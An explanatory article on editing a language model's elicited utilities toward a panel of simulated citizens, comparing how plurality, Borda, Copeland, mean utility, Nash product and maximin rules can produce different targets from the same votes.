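# Aggregation rules for turning simulated citizens' preferences into a single target utility

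## How is a language model's set of preferences edited to match a panel of simulated citizens?

Utility control is retraining a language model so that its choices between possible states of the world match a target its developers have picked. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method after measuring how 23 large language models chose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking explained most of each model's choices, and the rankings included preferences that no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, set out to replace such rankings with the views of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people selected by lot who meet to settle a contested political question.

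A second language model, larger than the one being trained, answered as one citizen after another, each time with a short profile of that person in its prompt. Each simulated citizen is called a persona, and the personas together form a panel. Personas disagree, but the model being trained needs one target for each question, so a rule has to combine their preferences. Different rules can produce different targets from the same votes. The justification for choosing one rule over another depends on what the personas provide and what the model learns from it.

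### From forced choices to utilities

The method starts with pairwise preferences, each recording which of two outcomes a chooser picks. Mazeika and colleagues wrote their outcomes as short sentences about the world, saying for example that the United States adopts a national carbon tax, that global poverty falls by 10%, or that the chooser receives a kayak. They show the model two such sentences labeled A and B, ask which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allow only the letter as an answer. Researchers call this a forced choice. When they write that a language model "prefers" x to y, they mean only that it picks x more often than y over repeated questions.

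Because a model's answers vary, most of the paper's measurements repeat each question ten times. They also swap the order of the options, since some models favor a particular letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. The paper interprets the constant "A" as indifference in a model that has no option to abstain, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. Utility models fitted to the averaged data also predicted unseen choices markedly better, which supports that interpretation.

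A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Such numbers exist whenever preferences are complete (the chooser can rank any two outcomes or call them equal) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). On this definition, utilities represent only the order of outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 represent the same ranking.

Real choices are noisier than that. A random utility model copes with the noise by supposing that an outcome's utility fluctuates around an average from one choice to the next, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome happens to stand higher at the time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone put forward the classic version in 1927. In the form that Mazeika and colleagues use, the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent, and the probability of choosing x over y is

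$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

Here μ is an outcome's mean utility and σ² is the variance of its fluctuations, so that d is the gap between the two means and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two fluctuating utilities. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The main alternative goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

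$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains that this formula follows when the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a Gaussian one.

Suppose the carbon tax has a mean utility of 1, a rise in interest rates has a mean utility of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under Thurstone's formula, the chooser picks the tax with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76% of the time. Bradley and Terry's formula gives 73% for the same gap of 1. If both standard deviations double to 2, the chooser still favors the tax by the same amount on average, but Thurstone's figure drops to 64%.

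Fitting finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the tax wins four of six comparisons with another outcome, and there are no other data, the gap in mean utility is 0.61 under Thurstone's formula (with standard deviations of 1) and 0.69 under Bradley and Terry's. If it wins all six, neither formula gives a finite answer, because no finite gap makes a choice certain. Only comparisons with other outcomes can then determine the gap. Mazeika and colleagues fit a mean and a variance for every outcome, and they reduce the number of queries by concentrating on pairs with similar fitted utilities and on outcomes with few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses their set-up to measure how coherent a model's preferences are, fixes every standard deviation at 1.

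The scale of the utilities has to be fixed somehow, because multiplying the preferences and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where they fit a model of the Bradley–Terry type to medical decisions. They set the noise to 1 and interpret only ratios. A utility of 1 in the example above therefore means one unit of that chooser's own noise, which makes it awkward to average the utilities of different personas.

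### The simulated assembly, step by step

Mazeika and colleagues began the editing experiment with 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs. They kept 12,746 of these pairs, about 18%, as questions.

For each question, the researchers drew six new citizen profiles from US census records and randomly assigned each a Democratic or Republican affiliation. They gave each profile to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with an instruction to speak and think in line with that person's biases and beliefs, and the model then chose between the two outcomes. This produced 76,476 votes in total. The researchers cite real citizen assemblies because deliberation can produce consensus on contentious issues, but their simulated citizens never talk to one another, so the procedure is closer to a very small opinion poll on each question.

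Because personas are drawn afresh for each question, hardly any persona answers more than one. The votes therefore cannot be used to fit a utility function for each citizen and then average across citizens.

The six votes on a question yield a pairwise share, the fraction of the panel that prefers one outcome to the other:

$$\hat{p}(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{\text{votes for } o_1}{6}$$

With six voters, the share can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Training uses this share as a soft label, so a 4–2 vote counts as 0.67 and is not rounded up to 1. A 3–3 vote counts as 0.5. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) handles ties in much the same way when it trains a scoring model on pairs of partial solutions.

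Training then adjusts the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that the probability it gives to the letter of each outcome approaches the panel's share. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Writing p for the panel's share and P for the probability that the model assigns to the first outcome's letter, the loss on one question, when the two letters take up all the probability, is

$$-p \log P - (1-p)\log(1-P)$$

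If the panel votes 4–2 for the first outcome, p is 0.67. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.64 at 0.67, and rises to 0.84 at 0.9. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches the panel's vote share, and favoring the majority more strongly than that increases it.

Training a model only on one-letter answers may damage its other abilities, so the authors add a second loss term to guard against this. They pass ordinary instruction-following text through both the model in training and a copy of the original. The second loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer on its way to an answer. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The authors also freeze the last part of the network, which turns hidden states into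 words, and report that the second loss then preserves performance.

Training made two passes over 10,196 questions, with another 2,550 held out for testing. The small model agreed with the majority of the simulated panel on 73.2% of the test questions before the edit and 90.6% after it. The unedited model therefore already agreed with the panel on most questions, and the edit removed about two thirds of the remaining disagreement.

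It is harder to judge how far this generalises. The 12,746 questions draw on only 373 outcomes, so the average outcome appears in about 68 questions. If the questions were split at random into training and test sets, nearly every test outcome would also appear in training, and only the pairings would be new. The paper also maps language models alongside simulated politicians according to their utilities for 150 US policies, and reports that the edit visibly reduces the model's political bias on this map. Since the panel drew Democrats and Republicans with equal probability, some movement of that kind is roughly what one would expect if the edit worked at all.

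The paper also tests whether the edited model still acts on its utilities. Before and after the edit, the model answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the score was the share of answers that matched its own highest-utility option. The score fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The paper describes utility maximisation as mostly preserved, which is fair as a comparison of the two scores, but this small model did not score high either time. The largest models in the same study scored above 60%.

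### Do elicited utilities govern anything besides the elicitation?

The museum question raises a doubt about the whole approach. Forced choices reveal a model's ranking, but they don't show that the ranking guides what the model does when nobody is asking it to rank. Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026).

The researchers first repeated the elicitation on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and fitted Thurstone utilities in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fits predicted unseen choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, so the rankings were coherent. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Each prompt had two versions,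 identical except that one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three language-model judges compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promised outcome.

Text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), not the clear majority expected if the rankings worked as incentives. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger utility gaps did not raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

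Zhou and Ackerman's controls suggest that this null result did not arise because the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. When the prompt included an exhortation to do well, the resulting text won 76.8% of comparisons, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models also did not ignore the promised consequences, since texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no cause attached. Stakes in the prompt can therefore change the quality of the output, at least for causes that safety training has probably targeted, but the models' own elicited rankings did not affect it. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost, and they note that results might differ in other settings.

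*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities and then asked the same models, in separate queries, which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the preference measurements and the donation advice correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. On a reading test that promised a donation to a named entity for correct answers, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no relationship. The study found no effect on longer agentic tasks.

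The donation question closely resembles the elicitation question, since both ask for a choice between two named things. The link between elicited preferences and behavior weakens when a task departs from that form. In their medical setting, Yamin and colleagues found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from dedicated elicitation questions with those estimated from play in strategic games. The preferences estimated from the questions put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment.

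This limits what the 90.6% figure can establish about utility control. Mazeika and colleagues trained and scored the model on forced choices, so the figure shows that the panel's views now largely determine which letter the model gives. The donation results suggest that the edit would carry over into advice and recommendations, and perhaps into refusals. The writing experiment gives no reason to expect a change in how well the model works for causes the panel favours. However, Slama and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman studied preferences that arose as a by-product of ordinary training. Utility control trains preferences in deliberately, and those might affect more of the model's behaviour or less of it. No test of this kind on an edited model has turned up. Until someone runs one, the choice of aggregation rule matters most clearly where a model has to recommend one outcome over another,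 and it may matter little elsewhere.

### The aggregation rules inside the procedure

Three steps in the procedure each apply an aggregation rule, although Mazeika and colleagues do not call any step that. The three rules are inconsistent with one another.

The most familiar aggregation rule is counting votes. Each persona gets one vote on its question, so a persona that finds two outcomes nearly equal counts as much as one that regards the first as a catastrophe. The forced-choice format doesn't record how strongly a persona prefers an outcome, and no later step can recover that information.

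Fitting a network to the shares adds another aggregation rule. Six new personas answer each question, but a single network has to reproduce all the shares at once. If a researcher later elicits that network's choices and fits utilities to them, the result stands in for a pooled fit, which is one utility model fitted to everyone's choices together. A pooled fit need not equal the average of the individual citizens' utilities. The shares may also be incompatible with any ranking. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and then no set of utilities reproduces all three results. How the network resolves such a conflict depends on the details of training rather than on a deliberate choice.

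Training aims to match the panel's split of opinion, but test accuracy measures only whether the model favors the majority's outcome. If the panel votes 4–2, an edited model that gives the majority's outcome a probability of 0.67 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as correct. Their training losses are 0.64 and 1.54, because the second model gives almost no weight to the two dissenters. The 90.6% accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which kind of model the edit produced.

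Tied votes are another case of this mismatch. A 3–3 vote works as a soft label but gives no majority to score against, and Mazeika and colleagues state no rule for it. Ties are probably not rare, since six independent voters split 3–3 about 31% of the time on a question that divides the wider population evenly.

Scoring the model against the share of the panel choosing each option, or training it only on the majority's choice, might have changed both the reported success and the finished model. By October 2026, no later experiment had turned up that edits a language model towards a simulated panel, and none that applies several aggregation rules to one panel and edits a model towards each result. Researchers have been readier to measure models' preferences, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does, than to edit them.

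Aouad and colleagues come closest to a comparison in their work on reward models. Developers fit these scoring models to people's comparisons of chatbot answers, then use them to steer training. The researchers built 200 personas from long interviews with real Americans, had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs, and fitted a separate utility function to each persona. They used these functions to compute the panel's true average utility as a benchmark. They then simulated individual votes from the same personas and fitted a single reward model to the pooled votes in two ways. The standard cross-entropy fit disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs, compared with about 8% for a fit whose loss depends only on which answer the votes favour in each pair.

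The two fits must therefore differ on at least four in every hundred pairs, though they use the same personas and the same kind of votes. Aouad and colleagues did not edit a language model, and their pairs were answers to users' requests rather than states of the world. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their model to the panel's shares with cross-entropy, the loss that did worse on Aouad and colleagues' measure.

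## How can different rules pick different targets from the same panel?

The two reward models that Aouad and colleagues fitted to the same votes disagreed on a few percent of pairs, but rules can diverge much further. In an invented example, a panel of 100 personas considers three outcomes: no carbon tax (X), a low one (Y) and a high one (Z). Each persona gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 100, and we assume for now that the scale means the same thing for everyone.

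| Group | Personas | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 35 |

Group 1 prefers no tax but hardly minds a low one. Group 2 strongly wants a high tax and gives X the lowest possible score. Group 3 prefers a low tax but has no strong feelings about the alternatives.

### Rules that need only rankings

Plurality counts only first choices. X gets 40 votes, Z gets 35 and Y gets 25, so X wins even though 35 personas rank X last.

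Pairwise majority holds a separate vote on every pair. Groups 2 and 3 both rank Y above X, so Y beats X by 60 to 40. Groups 1 and 3 rank both X and Y above Z, so Z loses to each by 65 to 35. Y is therefore the Condorcet winner, the outcome that beats every rival. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle (*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, 2021).

Copeland's rule scores each outcome by how many of the same contests it wins. Y scores 2, X scores 1 and Z scores 0. The rule uses only the winner of each contest, not the margin, and it still produces scores when there is no Condorcet winner.

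Borda's rule does use the margins. In its usual form, each persona gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last, which makes 125 points for Y, 105 for X and 70 for Z. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines the score from pairwise shares, as the number of voters times the sum of an outcome's shares against its rivals. For Y that is 100 × (0.60 + 0.65), or 125 again. Dividing this score by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the chance that a randomly drawn persona prefers the outcome to a randomly drawn rival, a form that suits language-model training. It is 0.625 for Y, 0.525 for X and 0.35 for Z.

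Y has the fewest first-choice votes but the highest Borda score, because nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. It also gives the classic objection that such a rule can reward bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

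Pairwise shares are enough to compute the Copeland and Borda winners, but not the plurality winner. Suppose the 100 personas had these rankings instead: 25 rank the outcomes X, Y, Z; 5 rank them X, Z, Y; 35 rank them Y, X, Z; 5 rank them Y, Z, X; 10 rank them Z, X, Y; and 20 rank them Z, Y, X. Every pairwise share would stay the same, but Y would have 40 first choices and win the plurality count. The simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues recorded only pairwise shares, so one could apply Copeland's or Borda's rule to its votes, at least on the pairs it covered, but not plurality.

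Even among rules that can be computed from shares, a small step in data preparation changes which one applies. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' split with a single label for the majority's side before fitting a reward model. In the idealised case where the model can give every answer its own score, fitting to these labels gives Copeland's ranking, while fitting to the shares gives Borda's.

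### Arrow's theorem and the way around it

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more outcomes, no rule based only on individuals' rankings can meet four modest conditions. The rule must produce a complete collective ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the individuals hold. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. No individual's preferences may decide every comparison regardless of the others' preferences. The collective order of two outcomes may depend only on how individuals order those two, which is called the independence condition.

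Plurality and Borda both violate independence on this panel. Suppose the 35 personas in Group 2 ranked the high tax second, behind the low one, instead of first. They would all still prefer Y to X, but the plurality count would change from 40–25 in favour of X to 60–40 in favour of Y.

Borda's rule fails in the opposite direction. If 25 of the 40 personas in Group 1 moved Z from last place to second, behind X, then X would keep its 105 points, Y would fall to 100 and Z would rise to 95. X would replace Y as the winner even though every persona orders X and Y as it did before. How a simulated panel's target ranks two outcomes can therefore depend on which other outcomes the developers put on the list and on what the personas think of them. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce cycles.

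Arrow's proof assumes that the rule receives only rankings. Group 2 ranks Z above Y above X whether its utilities are 100, 30 and 0 or 100, 99 and 98, so a rule that works from rankings must treat the two cases alike. Mean utility distinguishes them, and it meets all four demands. Averages are numbers, so they always form a ranking without cycles. If everyone gives Y more than X, Y has the higher average. No persona dictates the result. The averages for X and Y don't depend on anyone's utility for Z, so independence holds.

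However, the economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility returns if individuals have numerical utilities but nothing connects one person's scale to another's. Avoiding it therefore requires assuming that ten points for one persona mean as much as ten points for another. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption for AI systems. Doubling one person's utilities would not change that person's choices, so behaviour cannot reveal the right scale. Yet the doubling can change which outcome has the largest sum. They therefore prefer voting rules and accept the violations of independence that come with them.

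### Rules that need utilities

Mean utility weights each group's utility by its share of the panel and adds the results. For Z, this gives 0.40 × 25 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 35 = 53.75. Y averages 41 and X averages 30, so Z wins, although 65 of the 100 personas rank it last. Group 2 gains more from choosing Z over Y than the other groups lose. The choice lowers utility by 20 points for each persona in Group 1 and 15 points for each persona in Group 3, a total loss of 1,175 points. It raises utility by 70 points for each persona in Group 2, a total gain of 2,450 points.

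The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Writing w for a group's share of the panel and u for its utility, an outcome's score is

$$N(o) = u_1(o)^{w_1} \times u_2(o)^{w_2} \times u_3(o)^{w_3}$$

Under the product rule, doubling any one persona's utility raises the score by the same proportion, so a gain from 10 to 20 counts as much as a gain from 50 to 100. The rule therefore favours personas with low utility. Z beats Y by 44.2 to 40.1, a much narrower margin than under the mean. X scores 0 because Group 2 gives it 0, which makes the whole product 0.

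Maximin ranks each outcome by the lowest utility it gives anyone. That is 0 for X (Group 2), 30 for Y (Group 2) and 25 for Z (Group 1), so Y wins.

| Rule | Information needed | X | Y | Z | Collective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | top choices | 40 | 25 | 35 | X, Z, Y |
| Pairwise majority, Copeland | majority side of each pair | 1 | 2 | 0 | Y, X, Z |
| Borda | pairwise shares or rankings | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.35 | Y, X, Z |
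| Mean utility | utilities with comparable units | 30 | 41 | 53.75 | Z, Y, X |
| Nash product | utilities with a meaningful zero | 0 | 40.1 | 44.2 | Z, Y, X |
| Maximin | utilities with comparable levels | 0 | 30 | 25 | Y, Z, X |

Utility control trains a model on pairs of outcomes, so the whole order matters as well as the winner. The table contains four different orders, and there is no pair on which all the rules agree. For example, Borda and maximin both put the low tax first, but a model trained on Borda's order would favour no tax over a high tax, while a model trained on maximin's order would favour the high tax.

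The three utility rules belong to one family. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, set it out with equal weights. With the panel's shares as weights, the formula is

$$W_\alpha(o) = \left(\sum_g w_g\, u_g(o)^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At α = 1 this is the mean. As α approaches 0 it becomes the Nash product, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. Lowering α gives more weight to the people with the lowest utilities. On the invented panel, Z wins for every value from 1 down to about −0.65, and Y wins below that. For anyone who accepts this family of rules, the choice between a high and a low carbon tax becomes a choice of α, which the panel's answers don't determine.

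Zhong and colleagues also list which changes to the utilities don't affect each rule's choice. Multiplying one party's utilities by a constant can change the winner under the mean but never the Nash winner, so the Nash product avoids the problem of units. Adding a constant to one party's utilities never changes the winner under the mean but can change the Nash winner, so the Nash product needs a sensible zero. For example, if each group's utilities were measured from its own worst outcome, X and Z would both have a Nash product of 0, because each is some group's worst outcome, and Y would win.

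### Should the rule protect the worst-off?

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own place in it would look to the position of the worst-off. Maximin is the simplest formal version of that idea. Designers of software that recommends films or restaurants to groups use a similar rule called Least Misery. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reviews their research and reports that how well such strategies perform and how suitable people find them can depend on how preferences are distributed within the group.

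Those who train language models have a more specific reason to consider maximin. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model to score highly with a reward model, generally fits one such model to everybody's comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences. If φ* stands for the parameters of the reward model fitted to everybody and φ*ᵤ for those that would fit group u, their bound is

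$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here η(u) is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features the reward model uses. The guaranteed error is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences. The numerator includes a factor of 0.9 for a group with 10% of the data and 0.2 for a group with 80%.

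Their remedy has two stages. The first groups users without using predefined labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps. The second stage trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current model and updates the model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

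The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. One group, 80% of the total, preferred positive text, and the other 20% preferred short text. Training on one reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. Since a review can easily be both, the experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when its wishes are compatible with the majority's, but it provides little evidence about groups whose wishes conflict.

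The larger test is closer to a simulated panel, because GPT-4 played the human annotators, using prompts that described each group's preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 66.8% of the time and the other's 70.4%. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, it predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untrained version's on 50 prompts. On the first of three pairs of groups, the maximin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's. The single-reward model trained at ten to one won 55.1% by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's.

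The minority scored 10 to 15 points higher under maximin than under the ten-to-one model in all three pairs. The majority's scores did not fall in any pair, but with 50 prompts a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, so its results are best read as about the same. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, which probably made the method look more consistent. The experiment is still fair evidence that pooled training can harm a minority without benefiting anyone else, and that prioritizing the worst-served group corrects this.

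The invented panel is a harder case because its groups' interests conflict. Maximin picks Y over Z because the worst-off get 30 instead of 25, even though each of the 35 personas in Group 2 loses 70 and the average falls from 53.75 to 41. The rule would make the same choice if Group 2 had a thousand times as many members. It also lets a single worst-off persona decide the result. Adding one persona that gave Y a utility of 10 and Z 30 would change the choice from Y to Z. A simulated panel will contain some badly simulated personas, and maximin is more likely than an average to let one of them determine the choice.

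Finding the worst-served group also requires deciding where each group's zero lies, because comparisons fix only the differences between a reward model's scores. This decision is easy to overlook, since training runs with whatever zero the reward models happen to have. According to *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, balancing competing objectives makes this kind of training unstable, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

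The Nash product gives the worst-off some protection without letting their utility alone decide the outcome. Zhong and colleagues illustrate its appeal with two groups of equal size. One group's rewards are 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, and the other's are 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling everyone's votes gives a tie on every pair, so a single reward model cannot distinguish the three options and may pick A or C by accident. Mean utility is also tied, at 1/2 for each option. The Nash product and maximin both select B, the only option that gives both groups a reward above 0.

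Their method keeps a record of which party made each comparison. It fits a reward function to each party, on the assumption that all these functions draw on a small set of shared features, and then chooses the policy with the best Nash score under the least favourable rewards that the data still allow. (A policy, in this literature, is a rule that assigns responses to prompts.) They prove that the resulting loss of welfare is at most of the order of

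$$C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

where n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the smaller number of shared ones. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The middle term shrinks as parties are added, since each one helps to identify the shared features. The same bound holds if the mean or maximin replaces the Nash product. On this analysis, at least, a developer cannot plead that one of the rules is harder to learn, and has to choose between them on other grounds.

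The evidence for the method comes from simulation. Zhong and colleagues created 24 parties in three clusters, with nine possible actions in each of three situations, and varied the number of comparisons per party from 150 to 3,000. At every sample size, their method came closer to the best achievable Nash score than separate or pooled reward models did, and more data did not close the gap for the pooled models. The policy chosen for its Nash score also beat the pooled model on average utility and on the utility of the worst-off party. The experiment used no language model, and the parties' preferences were constructed to fit the theory's assumptions.

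Applying this to a simulated assembly would require a different design from the one Mazeika and colleagues used, because the guarantee needs many comparisons from each party and their personas hardly ever answered more than one question. Their profiles included a party affiliation, so a researcher could treat Democrats and Republicans as two parties that stay the same across questions and fit utilities to each. That would protect whichever party was worse off on average, but not a small group within either one.

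### Which compromise do people prefer?

Arguments about these rules often rest on a philosopher's reaction to a single example. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, instead surveyed online participants in the United States. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted views on three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waiting times or journeys, lengthened lives, or lowered the cost of a visit.

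In one scenario, the first proposal saved the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each of them $51. The second has the largest sum, 203 against 153 for the third, but the third has by far the largest product. The researchers systematically generated scenarios of this kind and selected 18 in which the sum and the product were largest for different proposals. They combined each scenario with each of four types of benefit and showed every combination to three participants, which gave 216 responses in each of four conditions. One condition showed only the numbers. The others added a bar chart whose area represents the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represents the product, or both.

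With numbers alone, 116 of the 216 responses (54%) matched the Nash product and 37 (17%) matched the sum, while guessing would match each 33% of the time. With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%. Even with the chart designed to favour the sum, only 26 responses matched it. Participants also preferred the Nash product to maximin where the two disagreed, and to the sum with an inequality penalty of any weight. Moore and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which people preferred the larger total to maximin. Maximin therefore has little support in this evidence, whatever its philosophical merits.

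The percentages are weaker evidence for the Nash product than they appear. The question asked participants for a compromise, a word that already suggests sharing. In the control scenarios, where both rules chose the same proposal, only 42% of participants who saw numbers alone agreed with the rules, which implies that many found the task confusing without a chart.

A deeper problem is that the participants saw dollars and days, not utilities. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. Someone who thinks the first $50 off a medical bill matters more than the next $50, and who then adds up the benefits, can therefore choose the option with the highest product. We can't tell from the responses whether a participant reasoned this way or rejected adding up altogether. A persona's utilities are supposed to include any diminishing returns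 already, so a preference for multiplying dollars doesn't establish that anyone would want to multiply utilities.

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models. GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did, but when the two rules agreed, it often chose something else, so neither rule describes how it chose. This matters when a language model is asked to summarise a panel's preferences fairly. Research reviewed in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* found that when nobody specifies a rule, a model's recommendations for a group can resemble an established aggregation strategy, but its explanations do not clearly match its recommendations.

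### How often do the rules disagree?

The invented panel was built to make the rules disagree, and on most real data they disagree less. Moore and colleagues counted how often the sum and the product choose different options. This happened in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) in *Value Kaleidoscope*, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas with weighted values for and against. It happened in 89 of 12,600 cases from the *Moral Machine* experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and in 3 of 291 cases from a third dataset. In their artificial scenarios, the rate depended heavily on which benefit values were allowed. The rules disagreed in 0.8% of cases when benefits could be only 1, 51 or 101, and in 17% when benefits could take any value from 1 to 101.

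*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player strategic games, found similar agreement among three rules. Maximizing the total payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, or the product of the payoffs (each measured from that player's worst result) selected the same best outcome in 90% of its scenarios. All the exceptions came from Chicken, a game in which each player hopes the other will give way. In Chicken, mutual cooperation often has the same total payoff as an outcome in which one player concedes, but the other two rules select only cooperation. The 90% probably overstates how often the rules would agree on contested policies, because they tend to select the same outcome in games where cooperation is good for both players.

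Rules that use only rankings have a longer empirical record. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings from sports results, music charts, and indicators of the quality of cities, countries and universities. From each source they drew 500 standardised elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Of these, 86% had a Condorcet winner. Plurality and Borda each selected that winner in 88% of the elections that had one, and they agreed with each other in 74% of all elections. Without a Condorcet winner, agreement between most pairs of rules dropped by 27 to 48 percentage points.

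A "vote" in these data may be one lap of a Formula 1 race or a country's daily music chart, and none of the voters is a citizen with an opinion. Only 37% of the elections based on city indicators had a Condorcet winner, against about 96% in the sources whose votes were most alike. Opinions on contested policies may be closer to the city data than to the charts, but that is a guess. I found no similar count for personas choosing between states of the world. The nearest is Aouad and colleagues' comparison of pooled fits with the personas' average utility, which concerned chatbot answers.

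Boehmer and Schaar also compared the complete rankings that the rules produce, which is closer to the task in utility control, where the model learns an order over hundreds of outcomes. The rules agreed much less on rankings than on winners. Only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences, had average correlations above 0.5 with one another. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Plurality did especially badly, because when 30 voters choose among 15 candidates, most candidates get few first choices or none. This problem would be considerably worse with 373 outcomes and a modest panel.

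## Who is on the panel, and how much should each persona count?

The carbon tax panel in the earlier example had 40 personas in Group 1, 35 in Group 2 and 25 in Group 3. Changing these numbers can change the winner even if every persona's preferences stay the same. The table shows the winner under each rule as Group 2, which strongly wants a high tax, grows from almost none of the panel to almost all of it, while Groups 1 and 3 stay in a ratio of 40 to 25. As before, X is no tax, Y is a low tax and Z is a high tax.

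| Rule | Winner as Group 2's share rises |
|---|---|
| Mean utility | Y up to 20.5%, then Z |
| Nash product | Y up to 29.3%, then Z |
| Plurality | X up to 38.1%, then Z |
| Pairwise majority | X up to 18.75%, Y up to 50%, then Z |
| Borda | X up to 18.75%, Y up to 58.1%, then Z |
| Maximin | Y throughout |

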